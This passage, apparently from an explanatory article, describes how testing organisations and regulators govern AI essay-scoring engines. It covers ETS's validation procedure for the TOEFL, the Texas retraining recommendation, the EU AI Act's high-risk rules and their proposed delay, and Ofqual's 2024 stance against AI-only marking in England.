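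Testing organisations therefore set much of the procedure themselves. ETS says that for the TOEFL, it trains the engine on human scores, tests it in a pilot, and then reviews it for fairness and bias. A technical advisory committee sees the results, and ETS implements its recommendations before using the engine. Such a committee can raise issues that a fixed threshold doesn't cover. In Texas, for example, the technical advisory committee recommended retraining the engine on each season's answers.

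The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems include checking training data for bias, keeping records, providing for human oversight and declaring accuracy. These requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so exam boards need to check which timetable applies.

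In 2024 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, told exam boards that using AI as the only marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules, which require human judgement in marking. An engine could still check human marks or flag answers for a second reading, but the rules would not allow the Texas arrangement, in which human raters never see most answers.
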